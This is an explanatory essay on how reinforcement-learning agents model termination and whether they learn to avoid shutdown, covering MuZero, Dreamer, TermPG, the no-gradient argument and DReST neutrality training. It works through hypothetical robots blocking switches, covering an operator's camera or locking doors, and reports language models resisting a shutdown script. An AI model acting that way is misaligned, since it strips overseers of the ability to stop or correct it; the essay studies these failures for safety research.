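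*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared the hidden states that a model predicts with those it computes from real observations. This is a more precise version of the comparison in Mountain Car. A perfect match scores 100 per cent. On a task where a cart has to swing up its pole, TD-MPC2 scored only 29.6 per cent after ten steps when it learned from camera images, although it could still solve the task. With exact positions and speeds as input, it scored 97.4 per cent.

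Much of the difference arose because a single image doesn't show speed. When the researchers supplied the true speeds along with the images, the score rose to 80.8 per cent, but the reward hardly changed. They collected the test data with a random policy, so unfamiliar actions may explain part of the mismatch. They can't explain all of it, because the model with exact inputs did well on the same kind of data. The result confirms that success at a task is poor evidence of an accurate model. However, the test episodes had a fixed length, so none ended early.

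Other studies show that models can either underestimate or overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test of TD-MPC2 on a task where it controls a running simulated dog. When trained without its planner, TD-MPC2 badly underestimated the value of a stronger agent's actions and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. Training with the planner, which tries many random action sequences, made the errors much smaller. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports that TD-MPC2 overestimated values on a humanoid running task, and links this to actions outside the training data. We therefore can't rely on a robot's value errors to make it leave its switch alone.

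Models that draw outcomes at random have a further source of error. If such a model draws "off" when the robot kept running in the recorded episode, MuZero's loss still pushes the predicted value of "off" towards the recorded value of "running". Voelcker and colleagues proved that this can distort the learned values even if the model's probabilities are perfect. If the robot learned its values only from such one-step comparisons, "running" and "off" would both end up at their average, 4.74. The robot would still value ordinary work at about 5.26, but it would greatly overvalue an action certain to cause a switch-off. Training on real observations of a switched-off robot would counteract this, provided the engineers store them.

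Models that predict images make a different pattern of errors. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, replaced parts of imagined Atari games with the real frames. Restoring the few moments around a reward or an ending removed a median of 70 per cent of the error in total reward, even though the predicted images looked no worse there than elsewhere. Correcting only the predicted endings removed 0.7 per cent. The models may still have predicted endings poorly, because the researchers checked their detector's accuracy for rewards but not for endings, and a 60-step stretch of play may contain no ending.

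One remedy for unreliable predictions about rare actions is to collect data on them deliberately. For one of its tests, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) trained a model on 48,000 steps, 44 per cent of which came from actions that the agent's policy had not chosen. The model, which predicts observations rather than values, exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of new observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed something new.

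Engineers could apply the same remedy to the robot by making it block its switch in some training episodes. Its model would then become more accurate about blocking, though probably not about a backup switch it had never encountered. But if the engineers recorded switch-offs as terminations, the robot would also learn more reliably that blocking leads to more reward.

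## What do models learn when they are also trained to predict endings?

MuZero has no output for predicting endings, so its model can assign the right value to unprotected work while representing the risk of a switch-off as a gradual fall in reward. Several other agents have such an output and are trained to predict the risk as a separate number, which planners can use in different ways.

### Dreamer's continuation predictor

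Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a world model and then trains its policy on trajectories that the model imagines. In DreamerV3 (2023), a small network reads the model's internal state and outputs ĉ, the probability that the episode continues. The target c comes from the record. It is 0 if the episode terminated at that step and 1 otherwise. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

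loss = −c ln ĉ − (1 − c) ln(1 − ĉ)

The loss is near 0 for a confident, correct prediction and very large for a confident, wrong one. If similar situations only sometimes lead to an ending, the prediction with the lowest average loss is the actual frequency, which is 0.9 for the robot working with an open switch.

Dreamer uses ĉ to scale the future reward it imagines. The return G from an imagined state is

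G = r + γĉ [(1 − λ)v′ + λG′]

where r is the predicted reward, v′ is the estimated value of the next imagined state and G′ is the return from there. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent relies on later imagined rewards instead of the value estimate. Each ĉ multiplies everything that comes after it. Steady work is therefore still worth 5.26 and blocking 9, so a Dreamer-style robot has the same reason to block its switch as a MuZero-style one.

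Training on endings changes which models fit the data. A model that includes a weakening battery but no switch-offs would predict a continuation of 1 and have a very large loss at every recorded switch-off. The predictor also distinguishes a robot that is off from one locked in an empty room, because only the locked-in robot's episode continues.

A separate estimate of the risk can also carry over to a new job. Suppose the robot starts receiving a reward of 2 per step under the same operator. Once the model has learned the new reward, it can reuse its old estimate of 0.9 and value unprotected work at 2/0.19, or about 10.5. A model that stored the risk as falling rewards would have to learn the new sequence of rewards.

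The predictor depends on the labels as much as a value function does. If engineers record every switch-off as a truncation, c is always 1 and the predictor learns that working carries no risk.

### Planning with uncertain endings

The original TD-MPC2 also plans with a learned model but has no termination output. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) adds one in its agent Puppeteer, which controls a simulated 56-joint humanoid. One TD-MPC2 model learns to imitate recorded human movements, and a second learns to direct the first through eight tasks, such as running down a corridor and jumping over gaps.

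An episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if any part of the body other than the feet touches the floor. Without this early termination, TD-MPC2 learned highly unrealistic movements. In most of the tasks, the reward grows with forward speed, so a planner that did not account for early termination could predict further reward for sliding or crawling after a fall.

Puppeteer's extra output predicts the probability of termination, δ̂, from the current hidden state and action. It is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as Dreamer's predictor, alongside TD-MPC2's other losses. In training, future value is cut off at the recorded endings, but during planning the agent has only noisy predictions. If the planner cut a plan off whenever δ̂ passed some threshold, a small error in δ̂ could determine whether any of the plan's later reward counted.

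Puppeteer therefore makes a soft cut. It keeps a running weight that shrinks as predicted termination probabilities accumulate, and multiplies later rewards and values by it. One natural way to compute the weight is as a product:

wₖ = (1 − δ̂₀)(1 − δ̂₁) … (1 − δ̂ₖ₋₁)

If a plan has a predicted 60 per cent chance of a fall at its second step, everything after that step then counts for 40 per cent of its value. The weight is also described as having a floor at 0, which a product would not need, so the program may instead subtract the probabilities from 1. At the robot's 10 per cent risk, the two methods differ little over a short plan. After three steps, the product is 0.729 and the subtraction gives 0.7.

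In this work, an ending is formally a function of the state, so Puppeteer's predictor has to learn which body positions count as a fall. This is close to learning a cause, because the rules end the episode when the body falls. A shutdown by an operator who reaches for a switch at random is not a function of the state unless the state includes the operator.

### When a threshold hides the risk

DWELL, a more recent agent described in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), uses Dreamer's method of scaling returns but makes some of its cuts hard. It builds on a frozen pretrained network that takes both images and text. This network serves as both world model and policy, with small trainable additions for each role. Over five visual tasks, DWELL had an average success rate of 38 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the best method that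 trained the same network on real experience alone.

Most of DWELL's imagined endings mark either the end of a task or the point where the agent stops imagining. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, an imagined episode stops once the predicted probability of success reaches 0.497. In the navigation and household tasks, it stops after a fixed number of steps. Only FrozenLake, where the agent crosses ice with holes in it, has an ending that resembles a shutdown, and the agent's own move causes that ending.

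A threshold is harmless in a puzzle where a given move either solves the level or does not, but it would mislead the robot. A 10 per cent risk never reaches a threshold of about 0.5, so every imagined working step would continue with certainty. After enough training on imagined returns, unprotected work would look worth 10 and blocking 9, so the robot would leave its switch alone even though the predictor had learned the correct risk. With Dreamer's scaling, the same prediction leads the robot to block.

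Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, describe JOWA, another agent that learns to predict endings but does not use those predictions in its search formula. JOWA learns 15 Atari games from stored data. One network predicts the next image, the reward and termination, and also estimates the value of each action, so learning to predict endings can shape the features on which the values depend. But the search formula adds up predicted rewards and a final value, with no factor for termination.

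### Learning what makes an observer stop the agent

In all of these systems, the ending is part of the game. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies endings imposed from outside, such as a passenger stopping a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. Of the work on predicting endings, this comes closest to learning shutdown mechanics.

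An observer watches the agent and adds up hidden costs. Each action a in a state s has a cost c(s, a), which the agent never sees. After h steps, the observer stops the agent with probability

ρ(c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(sₕ, aₕ) − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function ρ turns any number into a probability, and b sets the risk for an agent with no accumulated costs. A stopped agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

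The example of the robot's operator is the special case in which every cost is 0 and b is about 2.2, which gives a constant risk of 10 per cent per step. Suppose instead that the operator minds dropped boxes, and that each one has a cost of 1. The risk then rises to 23 per cent after one dropped box, 45 per cent after two and 69 per cent after three. It now depends on the robot's history, but an agent that knew the costs would need to remember only their running total.

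The agent estimates the costs from a record of the steps at which the observer did and did not stop it. For any guess at the costs, the formula gives the probability of each recorded stop and of each step without one, and the agent chooses the costs that make the whole record most likely. Because steps without a stop are also evidence, the method can assign costs to particular actions and not only to whole episodes. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in each estimated cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that point in an episode.

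The bound gets much looser when the risk is close to 0 or 1, because one more mistake then barely changes the chance of a stop. A robot that has blocked its switch would have a risk near 0, so it could go on dropping boxes and learn almost nothing more about what its operator minds.

The theoretical version of the method learns the environment's costs, rewards and transitions, and plans with all three. For larger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues built TermPG, which improves a policy directly instead of searching through imagined futures. It splits the record into overlapping windows of recent steps, labels each by whether it ended in a stop, and trains three networks to estimate the costs. The policy receives the running total of these costs as an extra input. The agent also discounts future reward by its estimated chance of surviving the next step, so its discount factor falls as costs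 build up. This survival estimate is in effect a continuation predictor that takes into account what the agent has done.

TermPG uses the lowest of the three networks' cost estimates. As a result, it initially treats unfamiliar actions as unlikely to get it stopped, and tries them.

The main experiments used a driving game in which the agent earns reward for overtaking on an endless five-lane road. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the coins on the road. The agent could see the coins, but it could learn to avoid them only from when the passenger stopped the drive. In another version, five people watched recorded drives and marked where they would have stopped them because of "continual discomfort". A model trained on their 512 stops then played the passenger. The researchers also tested simplified Atari games with an observer whose dislikes were hidden from the agent. In Breakout,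 for example, the observer disliked the paddle staying at the sides of the screen.

| Agent | Coins | Human stops | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the stops | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Has a memory but no cost estimates | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Pays a penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| TermPG without the changing discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

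The scores are average rewards, not counting penalties. TermPG did better than the three simpler agents in all four columns, but most of its advantage disappeared without the changing discount. The agent therefore had to both estimate the costs and use them when it valued the future. TermPG still worked well when it assumed that the observer's memory was half or twice its real length, so it did not need an exact model of the observer.

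TermPG learns more than a plain continuation predictor, because it uses costs to estimate which actions raise the risk of being stopped. This can be what a designer wants, since the car learns to drive in a way its passengers accept. But the same method would apply to an action that disabled the observer. Tennenholtz and colleagues allow negative costs, which they intend for good behaviour that makes up for earlier mistakes. If the robot covered the operator's camera and stops became rarer, the method would give covering the camera a negative cost too, because its estimate doesn't distinguish behaving better from being harder to stop. A cost of −5 would cut the risk from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

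The published tasks contain no such action, so this is an inference. It follows because, as Tennenholtz and colleagues stress, avoiding termination and maximising reward are the same goal in their model, since an agent that survives longer collects more reward.

### Predicted endings in a text world

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* measures how often a model predicts the endings that happen. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science tasks, a language model serves as the world model and writes the next observation word for word. When the simulator ends a task, the observation includes a note that the task was completed or has failed, and the model can predict this note like any other text.

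A world model that kept training on the agent's new experience predicted an ending at 73 to 75 per cent of the steps that ended an episode, compared with 49 to 52 per cent for a model that stayed fixed after its initial training. This gap was present from the first phase of the comparison. Over the whole run, the share of observations that the fixed model predicted exactly fell from 81 to 68 per cent as the agent's behaviour changed, but it still predicted about half of the endings.

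The comparison is limited because each model was tested on the endings that its own agent brought about, and because there was only one run with a fixed model, against three with updating. The figures also leave out false alarms, where a model predicted an ending that did not come. If the figures include episodes that the 40-step limit cut short, some misses were unavoidable, because the world model's input does not contain the step number.

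These episodes end when the agent finishes the task or fails it, typically by giving an irreversible command to focus on the wrong object. The model receives the two things it needs to predict such a failure, the task description and the command the agent is about to give. None of the episodes ends in a shutdown, however, and a person's decision to switch off a robot may not show up in the robot's input until it is too late to predict the shutdown.

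Predicted endings were nevertheless very useful to this agent, which gives a predicted completion a value of 1, a predicted failure a value of 0, and everything else a learned value. The researchers tested its preferences by trying two actions from the same situation and playing both to the end. Late in training, among pairs whose outcomes differed, the agent preferred the action with the better outcome 95 per cent of the time when the model predicted that one action would end the episode, and 62 per cent of the time when it predicted that both episodes would continue. If this carried over to the robot, an explicit prediction of a switch-off would guide its choices more reliably than a value estimate alone.

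An agent can also ruin its chances of success without ending the episode. In one task, the agent had to focus on a non-living thing and move it into a box. Focusing on the air was a valid command, but the agent could not then put the air in the box. None of 24 attempts succeeded after that command, compared with 19 of 24 after going to the hallway. An ending predictor would correctly predict that the episode continues. Only the value estimates reflected the lower chance of success, so a robot would need both kinds of prediction to distinguish being switched off from being unable to complete its task.

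### Keeping the switch in the model

Training a model to predict endings encourages it to represent a switch that affects them. Other losses can lead the model to keep information about a switch that affects neither endings nor reward. Popovici (2025), in *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, added two of these losses to MuZero, one at a time.

The first is a *reconstruction loss*. A decoder turns each predicted hidden state into an image, and training reduces the squared difference from the real image:

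loss = (1/K) Σ (i = 1 to K) ‖oₜ₊ᵢ − ôᵢ‖²

Here o is the real image, ô is the reconstruction and K is 5. The second is EfficientZero's *consistency loss*, which trains the model to match predicted hidden states to real ones.

Popovici trained agents on about 100,000 steps each of Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pacman. The consistency loss improved scores in some cases. The reconstruction loss did not improve them and could make them worse. The effects of both losses depended heavily on their weight relative to MuZero's own losses. The thesis did not measure what the hidden states contained, so its evidence is about how these losses affect scores. An engineer who wanted MuZero to keep track of a visible switch by reconstructing images might have to accept lower scores.

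We can only infer how well either loss would preserve the switch. A reconstruction loss penalises every wrong pixel, including those that show the switch, but the penalty is small if the switch is small. A light that covers 4 pixels of an 84 × 84 image takes up about 0.06 per cent of it, so a network with limited capacity may still leave it out.

A consistency loss gives no such guarantee. If the network leaves out the switch both when it reads a real image and when it predicts the next state, the two states still match and the loss is as low as before. Li and colleagues note that their own agent's predictions could likewise match its later states while containing nothing useful. They therefore tie DWELL's internal states to the output of a separate, pretrained vision network. Removing this tie lowered success on Sokoban and in the navigation task, and removing the loss for predicting future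 states lowered it much further.

EfficientZero's hidden states preserved the basic content of future screens, so a consistency loss can help in practice. But even a perfect representation of how the switch looks does not include the fact that pressing it ends the episode. To learn that, the model also needs training on recorded endings, or on the reward that stops when the episode ends.

### Does the predictor capture the cause?

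A predictor can be accurate on every record and still be wrong about what causes a shutdown. Suppose the operator always turns on a lamp one step before switching the robot off. A predictor that gives a continuation of 0 when the lamp is on and 1 when the lamp is off makes no mistakes. It has learned that the lamp comes on before a shutdown, but no one can tell from the records whether it has learned anything about the operator.

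Researchers could test whether a predictor represents the operator or relies on the lamp by separating the two. They could tape over the lamp while the operator carries on as before. A predictor that represents the operator should then lower its estimated probability that the episode continues after ordinary working steps, while one that relies on the lamp would keep it at 1. They could also light the lamp with no operator in the building. Only the predictor that relies on the lamp would then expect an ending.

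This difference matters for planning. With the lamp in view, unprotected work is worth about 5.74, because the robot always gets one more step of reward after the warning. If the robot can spend a step taping over the lamp, and its model treats a dark lamp as safe, the estimated value of taping is 9, but the real value is about 5.16. Because its model of how shutdown works is wrong, the robot would tape over the lamp to avoid being switched off. It would lose a step's reward and be switched off as often as before. After a few attempts, the new records would start to correct the model.

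None of the experiments above includes such a test. The driving game comes closest, since its designers made coins the real cause of the stops and the agent's behaviour improved accordingly. But they did not change the passenger's tastes or let the agent interfere with the passenger. In the version with human stops, nobody knows exactly what caused the stops.

Training would put little pressure on a predictor to learn what causes shutdowns if they are rare. If an operator presses the switch once in 10,000 steps, a predictor that always outputs this frequency has an average loss of about 0.001 per step. Perfect prediction would bring the loss to 0, so learning the whole mechanism would reduce it by at most 0.001. For the robot, which is switched off every ten steps, the possible reduction is about 0.33.

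Engineers could make up for this by training on more records of switch-offs and including episodes in which they taped over the lamp or lit it for no reason. Such data would help the predictor learn the real mechanism, but they could also help a planner avoid shutdown, as could deliberate practice at blocking the switch.

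## Does training without influence over shutdown keep a planner from avoiding it?

Engineers might set up training so that nothing the robot does affects when the operator switches it off, instead of teaching the robot what causes its shutdowns. They would hope the robot never comes to prefer late shutdowns to early ones, and so leaves its switch alone after training.

### The no-gradient argument

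Reinforcement learning improves a network through *gradients*, small corrections that make well-rewarded actions more likely. According to the *no-gradient argument*, these corrections cannot teach an agent to avoid shutdown if it has no influence over shutdown in training:

1. In training, no action changes the agent's *trajectory length*, the number of steps it takes before someone shuts it down.
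2. Reward therefore never favours an action for making the trajectory longer.
3. An agent acquires a preference only if reward favours acting on it.
4. The agent therefore acquires no preference for longer trajectories.
5. Without such a preference, it will not try to avoid shutdown.

The claim about reward is correct. Let P(L > k) be the probability that the trajectory lasts more than k steps. The value of taking action a in state s is then

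Q(s, a) = Σ (k = 0 to ∞) γᵏ × P(L > k) × E[rₖ | s, a]

where the last factor is the expected reward at step k if the agent is still running. If no action affects P(L > k), this probability is the same for every action. Two actions can then differ in value only because they bring different rewards at particular steps.

In the robot example, suppose the operator now switches the robot off with probability 0.1 after every step, whether or not it works. The switch has a cover that does nothing. Always working is still worth 5.26. Putting on the cover uses up a step, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.26. Training therefore discourages the robot from using the cover, but only because doing so wastes a step.

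Chance can still produce misleading corrections. Some learning methods make every action in a high-reward episode more likely, and this robot gets more reward from long episodes. If it happens to put on the cover during an unusually long episode, the method reinforces that action. Such corrections cancel out over many episodes, but some may remain after a short training run.

The argument's weak point is its claim that an agent develops a preference only if reward favoured acting on it. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar objection to Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible algorithms. Those algorithms ensure only that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent may still generalise wrongly and resist shutdown once deployed.

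### What happens when the switch can be blocked

Suppose the engineers move the trained robot to a building where the cover is real and blocks the switch. What the robot does there depends on how it chooses its actions.

The no-gradient argument works best for a robot that has a learned policy but no model. If the new building looks like the old one, the robot will go on ignoring the cover, because its network doesn't calculate what the cover would do. In a building that looks very different, its behaviour is hard to predict. It might put on the cover, but it would have no systematic tendency to.

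A MuZero-style planner is different because part of its preference is not learned. Its programmers wrote its search to add up predicted rewards, so it ranks a plan with ten rewards of 1 above a plan with five. This rule remains even if training provides no gradient toward it. But without influence over shutdown, training does not teach the model to predict different trajectory lengths for different actions.

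Without that belief, the planner behaves like the robot without a model. Its model assigns a value of 4.26 to the dummy cover and the same value to a real cover that looks identical, so the robot keeps working. The protection is weaker if training included no cover, because a value-equivalent model may assign any value to an action missing from its training data.

Now suppose the planner has a much more detailed model. From other tasks, it has learned that people cannot get through locked doors. In training, the operator always sat next to the switch, so locking a door made no difference to shutdown. In the new building, the operator has to come through a door that the robot can lock. The model correctly predicts that locking it will prevent a switch-off, and the search values locking at 9 and working at 5.26. The robot locks the door at the first chance, even though no action in its training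 affected its trajectory length.

The model does not have to be certain that the lock will work. If it predicts that locking will keep the operator out with probability p, and otherwise change nothing, locking is worth

9p + 4.26(1 − p)

This exceeds 5.26 when p is above about 21 per cent. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent. A patient planner will therefore lock the door unless its model assigns almost no probability to the lock having an effect.

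Thornley, Roman and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to make an agent believe that shutdown is impossible. They point out that the agent might discover the truth, or that the false belief might lead to others and make the agent less capable. A belief that nothing can influence shutdown has the same weaknesses.

### Where the missing belief could come from

A planner might still learn to avoid shutdown from endings within the task. Many Atari games end when the player runs out of lives, and MuZero learns to stay alive because it scores more points that way. Even if MuZero could not influence when an operator switched it off, its actions would still affect how long each game lasts. Training would then favour some actions because they make the game longer, and the no-gradient argument would cover only the operator's switch-offs.

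Such a lesson may or may not carry over to the switch. A robot that has learned to back away from anything that could knock it over might also back away from an operator reaching for its switch. If its records mark falls and switch-offs the same way, a value-equivalent model may not distinguish them.

Designers usually want an agent to avoid accidents but not shutdown. Thornley illustrates the difference with an agent that wants to cross a road and will be shut down at the sixth step whatever it does. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of being hit by a car and earns 3 on average. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it earns 4. Waiting protects the agent from the car without changing when the shutdown comes. An agent can learn this distinction only if its training data represent a crash and a shutdown differently.

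The belief could also come from continued learning after deployment. Suppose random noise in the search leads the robot to put on the real cover, and it then runs for 50 steps without being switched off. If the cover were useless, the chance of this would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. An ideal reasoner who had been 99 per cent sure that the cover was useless would now consider it 66 per cent likely to work. MuZero's network would change more slowly, because each batch of data adjusts it only slightly. But the new records would push it towards using the cover, so the no-gradient argument would no longer apply. Engineers could prevent this by freezing the network's weights before deployment.

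Pretraining on text is a third source. Written material describes off-switches, power supplies, shutdown scripts and the people who use them, so a language model can learn a good deal about shutdown mechanics before any reinforcement learning begins. Thornley accepts that agents may well understand their own situation by then, but argues that they would need long-term goals to have a motive for deceiving their trainers, and that they are unlikely to acquire such goals before reinforcement learning.

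### Language models and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published evidence in 2026 that language models can apply such knowledge. As Thorstad describes the experiment, they gave thirteen leading models maths problems, which the models requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

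An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the instruction stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

DeepMind's interpretability team then gave three leading models clearer instructions, explaining that to comply they only had to keep requesting the next task. This eliminated the resistance. So did telling the models why they were being shut down, even though the stated reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

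Thorstad argues that the original results are weak evidence about catastrophic risks. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single test, and most of the resistance that continued after instructions to allow shutdown came from one model. The first result is also unsurprising, because the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt their work.

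These criticisms do not affect what the experiment shows about knowledge. To resist, a model had to work out that a script would stop it and find a way around the script. A planner could resist without valuing longer trajectories for their own sake, and the experiment does not show that the models valued them that way. A goal of finishing the problems would be enough if the planner could predict that the script would prevent it from finishing.

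### A new choice about shutdown

The no-gradient argument also depends on the agent being neutral about anything its training left open. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give reasons to doubt this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider a trained agent that faces a choice about shutdown for the first time, in a situation unlike any it met in training.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward for each state. The goal only has to make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, so it may differ from the reward its designers used. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so an agent could have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of to the coin.

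In the new situation, one action shuts the agent down for certain, and the others lead to states it never visited in training. Changing the rewards of these states would not change its behaviour in training, so many different goals fit that behaviour.

The proof compares these goals in groups. Take any goal for which shutdown is the best choice, and pick a state to which the agent could keep returning. Then swap the reward for that state with the reward for being shut down. The agent can collect a reward for being shut down only once, but it can now collect the same reward in the other state again and again. Under the new goal, it therefore does better to avoid shutdown. If there are n suitable states, there are at least n goals that favour avoiding shutdown for every goal that favours it. An agent that learned one of these goals at random would avoid shutdown with a probability of at least

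n / (n + 1)

For a robot in a new building with three rooms where it could stay, this is 75 per cent. A room counts only if its discounted number of visits is greater than 1. If the robot needs d steps to get there and then stays, the condition is

γ^(d−1) / (1 − γ) > 1

The room can be up to 22 steps away with a discount factor of 0.9, but it has to be one step away with a factor of 0.5.

The result depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal that fits its training must be equally likely. There must be finitely many states and actions, rewards cannot be negative, and the discount factor must be high. The agent must also be unable to return to any state it visited in training.

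Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the goals are equally likely. Neural networks generalise from similar cases, so an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone too. If training placed no limits on its goals in new situations, the agent would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to leave it. Thorstad argues that an agent could likewise learn from experience to honour shutdown requests, and welcomes proposals to include many such requests in training.

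This is a good reason not to take the figure of 75 per cent literally. It also fits MuZero, whose reward predictions for new states come from a network trained on real rewards, not from a random draw. But the no-gradient argument still fails, because an agent trained without influence never gets the chance to honour or refuse a shutdown request, and so has no good behaviour of this kind to generalise. The most similar choices in its experience may be those in which it avoided a fall or a lost life, and generalising from them would make it more likely to avoid shutdown.

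### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley proposes letting the agent influence its trajectory length in training and rewarding it for being neutral about that length. The goal is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), which means that the agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

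Ordinary indifference would not be enough, because an agent that is exactly indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one will prefer the long one if it improves at all, and may then resist shutdown (Thornley, 2025). Under POST, the agent keeps choosing between the two lengths at random, however much better one becomes.

Outside training, an agent rarely chooses its trajectory length directly, but its actions make different lengths more or less likely. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them, just as a customer who likes every flavour of ice cream equally would not bribe the seller to get a particular one. POST then leads to *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to make one trajectory length more likely than another.

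In the robot example, a robot that lasts n steps earns n if it works throughout and n − 1 if it first uses a step to block its switch. Working is better for every possible n, so a neutral robot leaves the switch alone. A robot that maximises expected reward still blocks the switch, because it also considers that blocking makes a large n more likely. The neutral robot's comparison requires every length to remain possible after either action. Thornley argues that a competent agent would never treat any length as impossible.

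Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that a stronger version of neutrality makes an agent act like a reward maximiser that is certain it cannot affect its chances of shutdown. Engineers hoped to get this behaviour from training without influence over shutdown. But a neutral agent can know exactly how its switch works and still leave it alone, so learning that it can affect shutdown would not remove the protection.

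### The DReST reward

To train agents in this way, Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays the same environment many times in a row. Each run is a *mini-episode*, and the whole series is a *meta-episode*. In mini-episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The highest total coin value the agent could collect in a trajectory of the chosen length is m.

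Dividing by m removes the advantage of more time to collect coins. The factor with λ makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has chosen it. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long one in the first three mini-episodes. In the fourth, the best long trajectory gets a reward of about 0.85 and the best short one about 1.17.

The agent cannot alternate between lengths, because it has no memory of earlier mini-episodes and they all look the same. Its best policy is to choose a length at random each time and then collect as many coins as possible. Over 32 mini-episodes, an agent that does this earns about 32.7 on average, while one that always chooses the same length earns about 15.9. Thornley, Roman and colleagues proved that every policy that maximizes expected reward is fully neutral between lengths and collects the most valuable coins available for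 each length.

They first tested the method in small grid worlds with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The researchers measured neutrality with the formula

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, the highest possible score is 1. DReST agents scored 0.99, compared with 0.20 for ordinary agents. On average, they collected 90 per cent of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, slightly less than the ordinary agents' 94 per cent.

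In a complicated task, engineers may not know m. When the researchers didn't divide by m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89 per cent of the time.

### The 2026 experiments

Those agents stored their choices in a table and trained in the same grid world they were tested in. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in 200 grid worlds kept out of training. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, which corresponds to choosing between two lengths with odds of a little less than four to one. Their share of the coins available for their chosen length was also 11 and 18 per cent larger than that of ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting partly at random kept the DReST agents from fitting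 the training worlds too closely.

In June 2026, the team published results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts that offered a good and a bad option for each of two trajectory lengths. Before training, Qwen put 99.5 per cent of its probability on the longer options. After training, both models were tested on types of task they had not trained on, and they split their probability almost evenly between the good short option and the good long one.

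A harder test used 500 prompts in which the model could make a longer trajectory more likely. As with the robot's switch, doing so lowered the score for any given length but raised the expected score overall.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

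Neither model had trained on choices of this kind, so their training on simple choices between lengths had carried over to some extent. How safe the result is depends on how the model selects answers. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will almost never pay to influence shutdown. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, Qwen will still pay about three times in ten, and the chance that it pays at least once in ten independent opportunities is about 97 per cent.

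As a side effect of training, Llama tended not to influence shutdown on control prompts, even when doing so would have improved its score for every length. A neutral agent should take such an option, so Llama had partly learned to avoid anything that affected shutdown.

None of these agents plans with a learned value-equivalent model. PPO and A2C train a policy directly, and the language models only chose from written options. Applying DReST to MuZero might help, because dividing by m makes the best short and long trajectories equally valuable. A search that adds up predicted rewards would then gain nothing from a longer one. But MuZero's search concentrates on whichever action looks best, so a small prediction error could decide which length it chooses. Thornley, Roman and colleagues avoided methods that rely only on values because standard versions cannot learn to choose at random. MuZero's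 policy imitates searches that compare values, so it is unclear how well DReST would work.

### Costs of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent much less useful. He compares it to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will either go to jail or not, and either way you would be better off having kept the money. That argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent reasons the same way about its trajectory length, so it will pass up a longer trajectory half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect far more coins.

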